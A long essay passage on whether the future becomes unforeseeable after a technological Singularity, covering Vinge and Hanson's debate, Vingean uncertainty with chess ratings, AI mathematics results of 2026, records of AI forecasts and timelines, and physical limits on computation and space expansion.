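Hanson believed the future gets gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can see nothing. He thought the word "unknowable" had stopped a great many intelligent people from thinking any further, and he ended his comment by asking Vinge to disown it. Vinge admitted that he could not refute Hanson's claim that humans could understand higher minds at least in a general way, and for some years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible.

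In that moderate view, the self-aware part of a superhuman, which would make the final decisions, might be no more intelligent than a person. Most of what happens in a human brain is unconscious, and people rely on it for hunches and new ideas. A superhuman might work the same way with a vastly more capable unconscious, like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could then follow what it wanted and decided, though not how it arrived at its best ideas.

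Hanson found it hard to object to Vinge's milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants in a billion years might be very difficult for us to imagine. But Vinge expected the same change within decades, with the last part taking only a few years, and Hanson wanted an argument for that timing. He did not get one that satisfied him, and on 16 September he gave up and wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

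That is slightly unfair, because "qualitatively" does add something. Vinge explained it when he defended the term "singularity" against "horizon", which to him suggested the technology of the past. Human minds had been flexible enough to adapt to that technology, so a child born in 1500 but raised in 1900 could have learned to live there as well as anyone. Vinge thought the coming change would probably exceed this flexibility.

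Vinge also thought that the word "horizon" implies that the traveller who arrives is the same one who set out. He found the change from a four-cell embryo to a child too great to call the child an enhanced embryo. He had heard the opposite view in 1982 from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything Vinge said about the Singularity except the name. Moravec objected to the name because he intended to "ride that curve" himself and expected to understand what was happening all the way up.

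Vinge did not move steadily towards Hanson's position. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), his notes for a conference lecture, kept to the moderate wording that what comes after the Singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. Yet in 2008 he told Orban he was more strongly on the side of an event horizon than most people. He added the point might be moot if humans became more intelligent along the way.

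The inventions, concepts and experiences of a world run by much greater minds may well be harder to foresee than those of any earlier period. The debate discredited only the stronger claim that nothing can be known about such a world, which Vinge in effect stopped defending. The goldfish analogy supports neither claim very well, because a goldfish lacks the abstract thought that any human forecast would depend on.

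### Vingean uncertainty

The claim that things become harder to predict leaves open which things. Yudkowsky later gave an answer and named it after Vinge. It starts from the rule, set out in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

The argument for the rule uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves themselves, so a weaker player cannot always predict them. The same reasoning applies to Deep Blue's programmers, who had to give up the ability to foresee the program's moves to build something that played better than they did. It would also apply to each generation of superintelligence that designed a more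 intelligent successor.

The condition about perfect play is needed because some domains are simple enough to play perfectly. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses knows the best move in every position, and no opponent, however intelligent, can find a better one.

A reader of the article objected in a comment that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program by hand. This is correct, so the rule applies only to people with limited time and no machine to help them. As with Hanson's argument from general computers, the prediction is possible in principle but impractical. Finney wrote in 1998 that Deep Blue could look at billions of chess positions, and a person who checked one position every second would need about 32 years to check a single billion.

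Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew it would play to win, and they had good reason to think it would beat almost anyone. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result.

You can be surer of the result of a series of moves than of the moves themselves. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move by Deep Blue, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If you have no idea and there are 20 of them, you give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your percentages. Your forecast for the next move is then the same whichever program is playing, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably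 seen something good that you missed, and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your percentages leave out the fact that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead to winning.

Chess ratings make it possible to say how confident the forecast of a win should be. In the Elo system, a player who is rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

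E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

In the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a boastful club player gives himself odds of 40 to 60 against an International Master, a title that requires a rating of at least 2400. A woman works out that he would need a rating of 2330 for those odds, 70 points below the master, which matches the gap in the table. A player rated 1600 is 800 points below the master, so the master's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the master should score about 99 points, for example by winning 98 and drawing two.

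A spectator who doesn't know how the pieces move could make this forecast from the two ratings, because it relies on the record of past games and not on understanding how the master thinks. As the gap between the players narrows, the result becomes harder to predict from the ratings, but the stronger player's individual moves become easier to guess.

### How the world differs from chess

People knew Deep Blue's goal because its programmers wrote it into the program. If nobody knows what a superintelligence is trying to achieve, we can infer almost nothing about the future from the forecast that it will succeed. Arbital offers two ways around this. One is to recognise an effective method without knowing its ultimate purpose. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. The other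 is to guess that an agent's goal was whatever its past actions led to, and expect more of the same. Chess hustlers make money from people who reason this way by losing a few games for small stakes, so that opponents conclude they are weak players doing their best.

The rules of chess are also known, and anyone can list a game's three possible results before it starts. A forecaster of the wider world has no such list. In a LessWrong discussion started by DragonGod, one participant gives the example of a medieval lord facing a technologist who makes gunpowder. The lord might correctly predict that his enemy would take the castle. But if he had never heard of explosives, he could not have predicted that the walls would fall, and he would have prepared for a siege. His mind was no worse than the technologist's, and he could have learned to make gunpowder himself. A forecast can therefore fail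 just because the forecaster doesn't know what is possible, and a greater mind would probably discover more possibilities unknown to its observers.

DragonGod asked whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand, even given a billion years. A participant replied that nobody needs the answer to judge the danger, since an AI powerful enough to destroy us would be just as dangerous if we could in principle follow its reasoning. That seems right about displacement, but the question matters more for unknowability, because people can use a thought in their forecasts only if they can understand it, even if that takes them a week.

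In chess, one player's win is also the other's loss, so the rating gap predicts both. But humans and a superintelligence might want compatible things, in which case its success would not be our defeat. The gap also doesn't help when several minds of about equal ability want different things. The formula gives two equal players a score of 0.50 each, which favors neither, and a spectator who could not predict the moves could not predict the winner either.

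With those limits, Vingean uncertainty means that Vinge's two claims can both be true. If a superintelligence had aims that conflicted with ours, people could reasonably predict that it would prevail and still have no idea how it would do so or what it would build afterwards. A rating gap can't show whether its aims would conflict with ours.

### AI mathematics in 2026

For a long time the only examples came from games and animals. In 2026 AI models began to solve famous problems that the best human researchers had worked on for decades, so we can now ask how well people predicted the results and whether they can understand them.

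One of these problems is how quickly matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The ordinary method takes about n^3 steps for two n-by-n matrices. Volker Strassen found a quicker method in 1969, with an exponent of about 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer contains n^2 numbers and writing each one takes at least one step. IFLScience reported that most experts expected the true exponent to be 2, though they had no proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions on the matter were based on "a sense of how the world should be".

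An OpenAI preprint from November 2026 gives a proof, produced by an internal model, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. An earlier result had shown that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to 9/4, and the new proof shows that none can go below it. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news article, any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For two 100-by-100 matrices, that minimum is 15,812, whereas people who hoped for an exponent of 2 had imagined about 10,000 steps. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the value than by a proof of any exponent above 2.

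The experts were wrong about the mathematics rather than the mind that did the work, since they would have been just as surprised if a graduate student had found the proof. To predict the answer reliably, they would have had to solve the problem themselves, which is another example of Vinge's Principle. Such surprise is therefore poor evidence that a mind is beyond our understanding. The theorem even lets us predict with confidence that no machine, however intelligent, will find an arithmetic method that multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the bound permits.

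Understanding a proof afterwards is a better test, since a goldfish could not follow one however much time it had. This proof is fairly easy to outline. It relies on a different task, checking several separate lists for repeated entries. A network can do this by sorting each list and comparing neighbours. If matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4, the saving would let many such networks be compressed into one that is smaller than the task requires. That is impossible, so no multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, has confirmed the result for methods that do not use division.

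The details are harder to predict. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its collection of results as "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers". Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir found the text long and difficult to follow. When he and Ryan Williams of MIT worked through it, they noticed that one of the intermediate steps was a major theorem in its own right. It shows that a circuit of logic gates that tests whether a list of n items contains a repeat needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. For problems of this sort, researchers had been unable to prove that the number of gates must grow faster than n. Williams called the question "almost a black hole for research from the early 1970s". OpenAI had not mentioned the theorem, and Zamir could not tell whether anyone there had noticed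 it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

A company therefore published an important discovery, perhaps without any human knowing it was there. That is a new kind of event, and it fits Vinge's phrase about progress that is less understandable than before. But two people who read the text carefully found the theorem and could explain why it mattered. A separate paper on it had appeared by 4 December, ten days after the original.

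People may also fail to understand results because nobody has had time to read them closely. If machines produce theorems faster than people can study them, human understanding of mathematics will fall behind, even though somebody could learn any single proof.

The matrix proof counts against the simplest version of the goldfish argument, at least for the models of 2026. It is much weaker evidence about minds far more intelligent than those models, because the model learned mathematics from human writing, worked on a question that humans had posed, and wrote its answer in human notation. A mind that developed its own concepts would have to translate them for us, and nobody knows how long the translation would be. If a team of specialists needed a century to read it, the mind's reasoning would pass Hanson's test of being understandable in principle, but nobody could use it to make a forecast.

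Mathematics is also a field where a weaker mind can check a stronger one's work unusually easily. Any proof can be broken into steps small enough for a person or a simple program to check, so people can know that a theorem is true before they know why. People could check some of the facts behind a plan for reorganising an economy, but they couldn't verify the whole plan step by step. To judge whether it was likely to work and whether they would like the result, they would need a model of the world at least as good as the planner's, or a reason to trust the planner.

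## How far ahead forecasts have worked

Checking past forecasts can test part of the claim that the future is becoming unknowable. The relevant measure is the prediction horizon, or how far ahead forecasts of a given kind do better than guesses. It is a week or two for weather and many centuries for eclipses. If Vinge was right, the horizon for technology and human affairs should shrink as the Singularity approaches.

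### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict history, with or without intelligent machines. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked what he called historicism, the view that scientific laws let people predict the course of history. He counted Marxism as an example. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the 1957 preface, in which Popper wrote that his main arguments, developed by 1935, had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He had since found a refutation that held "for strictly logical reasons":

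1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defends the second premise by arguing that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. The argument about Deep Blue's moves has the same form.

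Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that if "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then by definition nobody has any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. Similarly, a teacher could truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains such questions. The article accepts that people will probably keep making discoveries that nobody anticipated, because they always have. The second premise then rests on experience instead of logic, so Popper no longer has a strict refutation, though this hardly helps forecasters.

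Partial predictions are a bigger problem for him. Early in the twentieth century some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. People can also know about a few important developments without knowing about many others.

Popper's argument applies equally to every period. It was as true for a scholar in 1500 as it is now, and it would be true for a superintelligence, which could not know its own future discoveries either. It therefore doesn't identify a date after which prediction fails. Like Hanson's view of the future, it suggests that as time passes, people continue to see about as far ahead as they did before. Vinge's strongest claim requires a fixed date beyond which nothing can be foreseen, even by someone living just before it. To get from Popper's argument to that claim, Vinge needs a reason why people would see less far ahead as the date approached.

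### What acceleration would do to forecasts

Faster progress would shorten the time over which forecasts hold. On Popper's account, forecasts fail because of new discoveries, and the passing of years matters only because it brings more of them. Suppose that forecasts of some kind hold for 20 years at today's pace of progress. If progress became ten times faster, the same amount of discovery would take 2 years, so the forecasts would hold for only 2 years. At a hundred times today's pace, they would hold for about ten weeks.

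The horizon also shrinks in advance if people expect the pace of progress to keep rising. Suppose the pace doubles every year. After T years the world has gone through (2^T − 1)/ln 2 years of progress at today's pace, so a 20-year horizon shrinks to about 3.9 years. A forecaster five years from now, when the pace would be 32 times today's, could see about six months ahead. The horizon would keep shrinking but never reach zero. Such a period would look like Vinge's wall to people today, who couldn't see far into it, but people living through it could still see a short way ahead.

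The best-known case for a tenfold speed-up comes from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold and the stock of computers to run it grows 2.5-fold. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate.

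They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, or roughly double each year. A tenfold increase would not be enough because some work would be duplicated and new ideas get harder to find. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment that thinking cannot replace. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer train larger models and AI does not speed up its own development, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in ten years.

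That leaves a wide margin, but the allowance for experiments is a guess. A 10,000-fold increase in thinking would do little to shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth of progress even if some fields move slowly. In other fields, they argue, AI could reuse old data, run simulations and design much better experiments. They consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, and they think AI is fairly likely to do so within ten or twenty years.

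MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate faster progress by replaying the last century at ten times its real speed, starting in 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If everything accelerated equally, the same events would happen in the same order, and a forecaster would only need to change the dates. But people cannot think or learn ten times faster, so they would be like someone living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

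In a Singularity, forecasts about different things would go out of date at different speeds. A forecast of when the United States will next elect a president would be as reliable as ever, while a forecast of what weapons the winner will command might be out of date within a year. Forecasts of what people will decide could also get worse, because people would have less time to think and might make more mistakes.

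### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, and nobody had the means to create superhuman intelligence by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on difficult science questions. Vinge also gave a wider range of 2005 to 2030. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. The thirty-year prediction has missed by almost four years so far, which would be a small error if superhuman intelligence arrived in 2027 but a large one if it took until 2050.

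He also expected people to see signs on the way, with automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs and even radical ideas spreading quickly and soon seeming ordinary. The prediction about ideas is too vague to score, but the one about automation has come true in programming. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products (Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*). The record is mixed in other fields, where some employers boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies (*Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*). Ordinary automation would produce the same signs, so they are weak evidence that a Singularity is near.

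Vinge forecast hardware progress better than the route to superhuman intelligence. He would have taken a levelling-off in hardware performance in the early 2000s as a sign against the Singularity, and that didn't happen. But he thought amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building artificial minds, and so far artificial minds have come much further.

Kurzweil, who popularized the term "Singularity", predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by about 2029 and that human and machine intelligence would merge by about 2045. Neither date has arrived. Forecasters currently disagree so widely that some would call 2029 late and others decades too early.

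### Forecasts from 2022 and 2025

Better evidence comes from people who gave probabilities for precise outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. It asked them 172 questions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. By 2025 it knew the answers to 38. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI in fact achieved:

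| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event that a forecaster gives a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times, and one such event proves little. The four results are not independent, because the general improvement of language models contributed to all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Still, a group chosen for its accuracy had largely ruled out what happened within three years.

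The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. Progress in these fields was slower than expected, so large errors in forecasts two or three years ahead don't necessarily mean that technology is accelerating.

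Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than most individual forecasts and slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. By the strict definition of a prediction horizon, which requires forecasts to beat a simple guess, expert judgement added little even at three years.

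Forecasts for a single year have gone better, at least for test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
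| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Security competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were accurate on the first two tests and somewhat low on the next two. They were much less accurate about AI's effects in the world, with revenue nearly double the forecast and public concern less than a third of it. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so forecasting a year's test scores well does not show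 who is right about the longer run.

A second record, covering more years, comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors and researchers. Each edition ends with predictions for the following twelve months, which the writers later grade. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The predictions range from research to politics, and the writers chose them to be interesting, so a success rate of about half shows little about how far ahead forecasts work unless we know how likely each prediction seemed beforehand.

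### The dates forecasters now give

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive. Because people use that term loosely, the institute defined it as an AI that is on sale and meets two tests. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile did in 2025. It must also cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The panel forecast whether, and when, more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed.

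According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median arrival year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The typical expert therefore gave AGI about a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of 80 per cent. Experts also gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039 if AGI arrives this century, or about 20 per cent overall.

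The institute also asked experts and superforecasters how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The top level is an effect comparable to the rise of humans, the comparison Vinge favoured. Experts gave that level an 11 per cent chance on average, and superforecasters 8.5 per cent. Both groups thought an effect like that of electricity was most likely.

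In that survey, the institute asked forecasters to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that any AI would complete four times out of five by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median answers were 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the forecasters had expected over eight months came in under three weeks.

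Other forecasters expected much faster change. In early 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario is useful for measuring foresight mainly because it gave numbers for the years in between. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on those numbers had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the events they described were on schedule. In July they revised the figure to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own predictions, though the results are less favourable than one might expect from a self-assessment.

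The group has changed its dates several times since. After the February grading, it expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). He defined this as the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, and the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

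Less than three months later, these forecasts changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, had given an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group defines this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

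They estimate that AI is now speeding up its own development about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, though the scenario's other quantitative predictions are behind schedule. A forecast can get the order of events right and still predict some too early and others too late.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who publish their dates for AGI. They moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Good forecasters should revise in both directions, because anyone who could predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. But if three months of news can move the expected date by more than a year, the previous estimate was not very precise.

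### The declarations of 2026

While forecasters argued about dates, several leaders of AI companies said that the Singularity was near or had started, though they used the word in different senses.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on 20 May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He described recent progress with AI agents as a dress rehearsal, so he considered the event still ahead. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July without defining the term. He had said in February 2025 that we were on its event horizon.

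In a podcast released three days after Musk's post, Altman said much the same. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. He had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this was different from an AI updating its own code with no human involved. His use of "singularity" is closest to the beginning of Good's intelligence explosion. He also said on the podcast that the Singularity would be "hugely positive", a confident forecast about a period that Vinge thought nobody could foresee.

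Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest account in a lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. In the published text (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*), he describes the singularity as a future in which AI advances science and technology so quickly that people struggle to keep up, which Bostrom called verticality. As evidence, he said that AI had begun to do original work in mathematics and biology and to operate laboratory equipment, and that Anthropic's researchers now produced almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

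Clark called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but then used models to look ahead. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he presented an extreme scenario in which the American economy grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is about 9 per cent a year, which would be extremely fast for a rich country, though China grew at about that rate for decades. Clark had also said in June, according to Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, that AI might start designing its own successors in 2028. He therefore did not think the Singularity had to wait for AI to design its successors, which Good and Vinge considered the central mechanism.

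Critics mostly replied that the old definition had not been met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it had, because Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but noted that current systems still cannot keep learning after training. He also compared the Singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not notice the moment of crossing. Shivam reports both men's comments to Business Insider.

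Marcus went through the possible meanings of "Singularity" one at a time. He wrote that there is no age of abundance, that people can still switch the machines off, and that nobody has merged with AI through a brain implant. To judge whether machines are far beyond any human, he used his earlier list of ten things that AGI should be able to do, and counted at most two that AI could manage. He wrote before the mathematical results of the autumn, so that count may be out of date. He also didn't think we had reached a moment when we can no longer see ahead, but he gave little argument for this.

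The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman replied in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), after many of those results had appeared. He accepts that AI programs can now improve some of their own parts, including the code they use to make further changes. But people still set the objectives, and he sees a great difference between improving components under human direction and a process that keeps itself going. He expects any major advance in AI that needs new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future. METR's estimate, published a few weeks later, counts somewhat against him because it attributes most of the recent acceleration at one company to AI, but it does not establish that the process could continue without people.

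### Whether foresight has shortened

None of the four declarations was about unpredictability, so they don't show whether people can now forecast less far ahead than before. Testing that would require forecasts on similar questions, made equally far ahead, in several different decades. The forecasts described above come from different groups answering different questions, and they cover only a few years.

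There are some signs that the forecasting horizon is shortening. In 2022, skilled forecasters gave AI very little chance of doing what it had done by 2025, and a specialist group changed its expected date by more than a year between August and November 2026. If METR's estimate is right and applies to all of AI, acceleration would halve the horizon for forecasts about AI, but it would not yet affect forecasts about housing or steel.

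But many of the errors have been in the same direction. Forecasters in 2022 consistently underestimated AI test scores, and people can correct a consistent error once they notice it. Extending the trend would have worked well. The AI Futures Project expected fast progress, and after the first year of its predictions it was wrong about the pace by a factor of about 1.5, which is close enough to be useful. The 1960 population forecast also failed, but intelligent machines did not cause that failure.

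If machines became better forecasters than people, anyone who could use them might also be able to forecast further ahead. That had not happened by mid-2025. Professional human forecasters outscored AI programs in all four quarterly contests summarised by *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), and their lead was larger in the last two than in the first two. The article also casts doubt on several claims that AI has equalled superforecasters, because those studies tested AI on past events whose outcomes may have leaked into its data.

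Wide disagreement among forecasters is the clearest sign of how little anyone can foresee. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Six months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given about a 20 per cent chance of reaching a broadly similar milestone by 2039. New evidence from those six months explains part of the difference, and the definitions don't match exactly. If such an AI exists by the end of 2027, the panel will have been wrong by decades about something less than two years away. If none does, the AI Futures Project could still say that it never put the odds much above even.

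## What could be predicted about the world afterwards

The faster things change, the less far ahead forecasters can predict by extending trends, and today's trends might not continue at all if minds far more capable than ours were shaping events. People have also tried to predict what would follow the Singularity without relying on trends, by reasoning from the laws of physics, from what almost any agent would find useful, and from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence.

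### What physics rules out

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed starting with what no mind could do. Under Einstein's special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nielsen thought this made such signals very unlikely, even for a superintelligence. People can also discover a limit long before anyone builds the technology that would run into it. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and measure might be attainable after the Singularity, but he agreed that Nielsen had found exceptions.

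Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run, whatever its design. A computer processes information by moving physical systems from one state to a clearly different one, and in quantum mechanics the minimum time for such a change depends on the energy available. A computer with energy E can perform at most

4E/h operations per second

where h is Planck's constant. If all the mass of a kilogram counts as energy, the maximum is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise it, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly in proportion.

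That is more than 10^30 times the speed of a machine with eight AI chips of the early 2020s. If speed doubled every two years, computers would take about 200 years to reach that limit, so it rules out very little in the near future. If speed doubled every month, they would take only about eight years.

*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* lists two more limits. Information cannot travel faster than light, and erasing one bit at temperature T produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a computer that uses one watt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits a second.

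People have sometimes been wrong about where such limits lie. In the 1950s von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must produce this minimum heat. Rolf Landauer of IBM later showed that only operations that lose information must do so. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done without such operations, which removed the supposed limit on computing without any change in the laws of physics. Lloyd's speed limit also needs qualifying. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) described theoretical quantum systems that compute arbitrarily fast with a given amount of energy. He concluded that a limit on speed needs further assumptions, for example about how densely a computer can store information. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still uses the energy limit, and measures a problem's difficulty by the smallest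 product of energy and time that any physical process needs to solve it.

All these forecasts assume that a superintelligence would not discover new physics that removes the limits, as *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) states explicitly. New theories have both tightened and loosened limits. Newton's mechanics allowed any speed, and relativity imposed a maximum. But a chemist in 1890 who assumed that fuel had to burn would have calculated a maximum energy per kilogram billions of times lower than the figure Lloyd uses.

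### Expansion into space

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, examined whether known physics allows this. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to work out which machines are compatible with known physics and plausibly within reach of future engineers. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and to automate any task.

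Armstrong and Sandberg thought that a self-copying machine could weigh as little as 30 grams, because an acorn weighs about a gram, runs on sunlight and builds a large structure that produces more acorns. The machine would also need a rocket to slow down on arrival. They calculated that a probe could stop from 50 per cent of the speed of light with a fission rocket, 80 per cent with a fusion rocket and 99 per cent with an antimatter rocket. Launching enough probes to begin colonising the whole reachable universe would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours.

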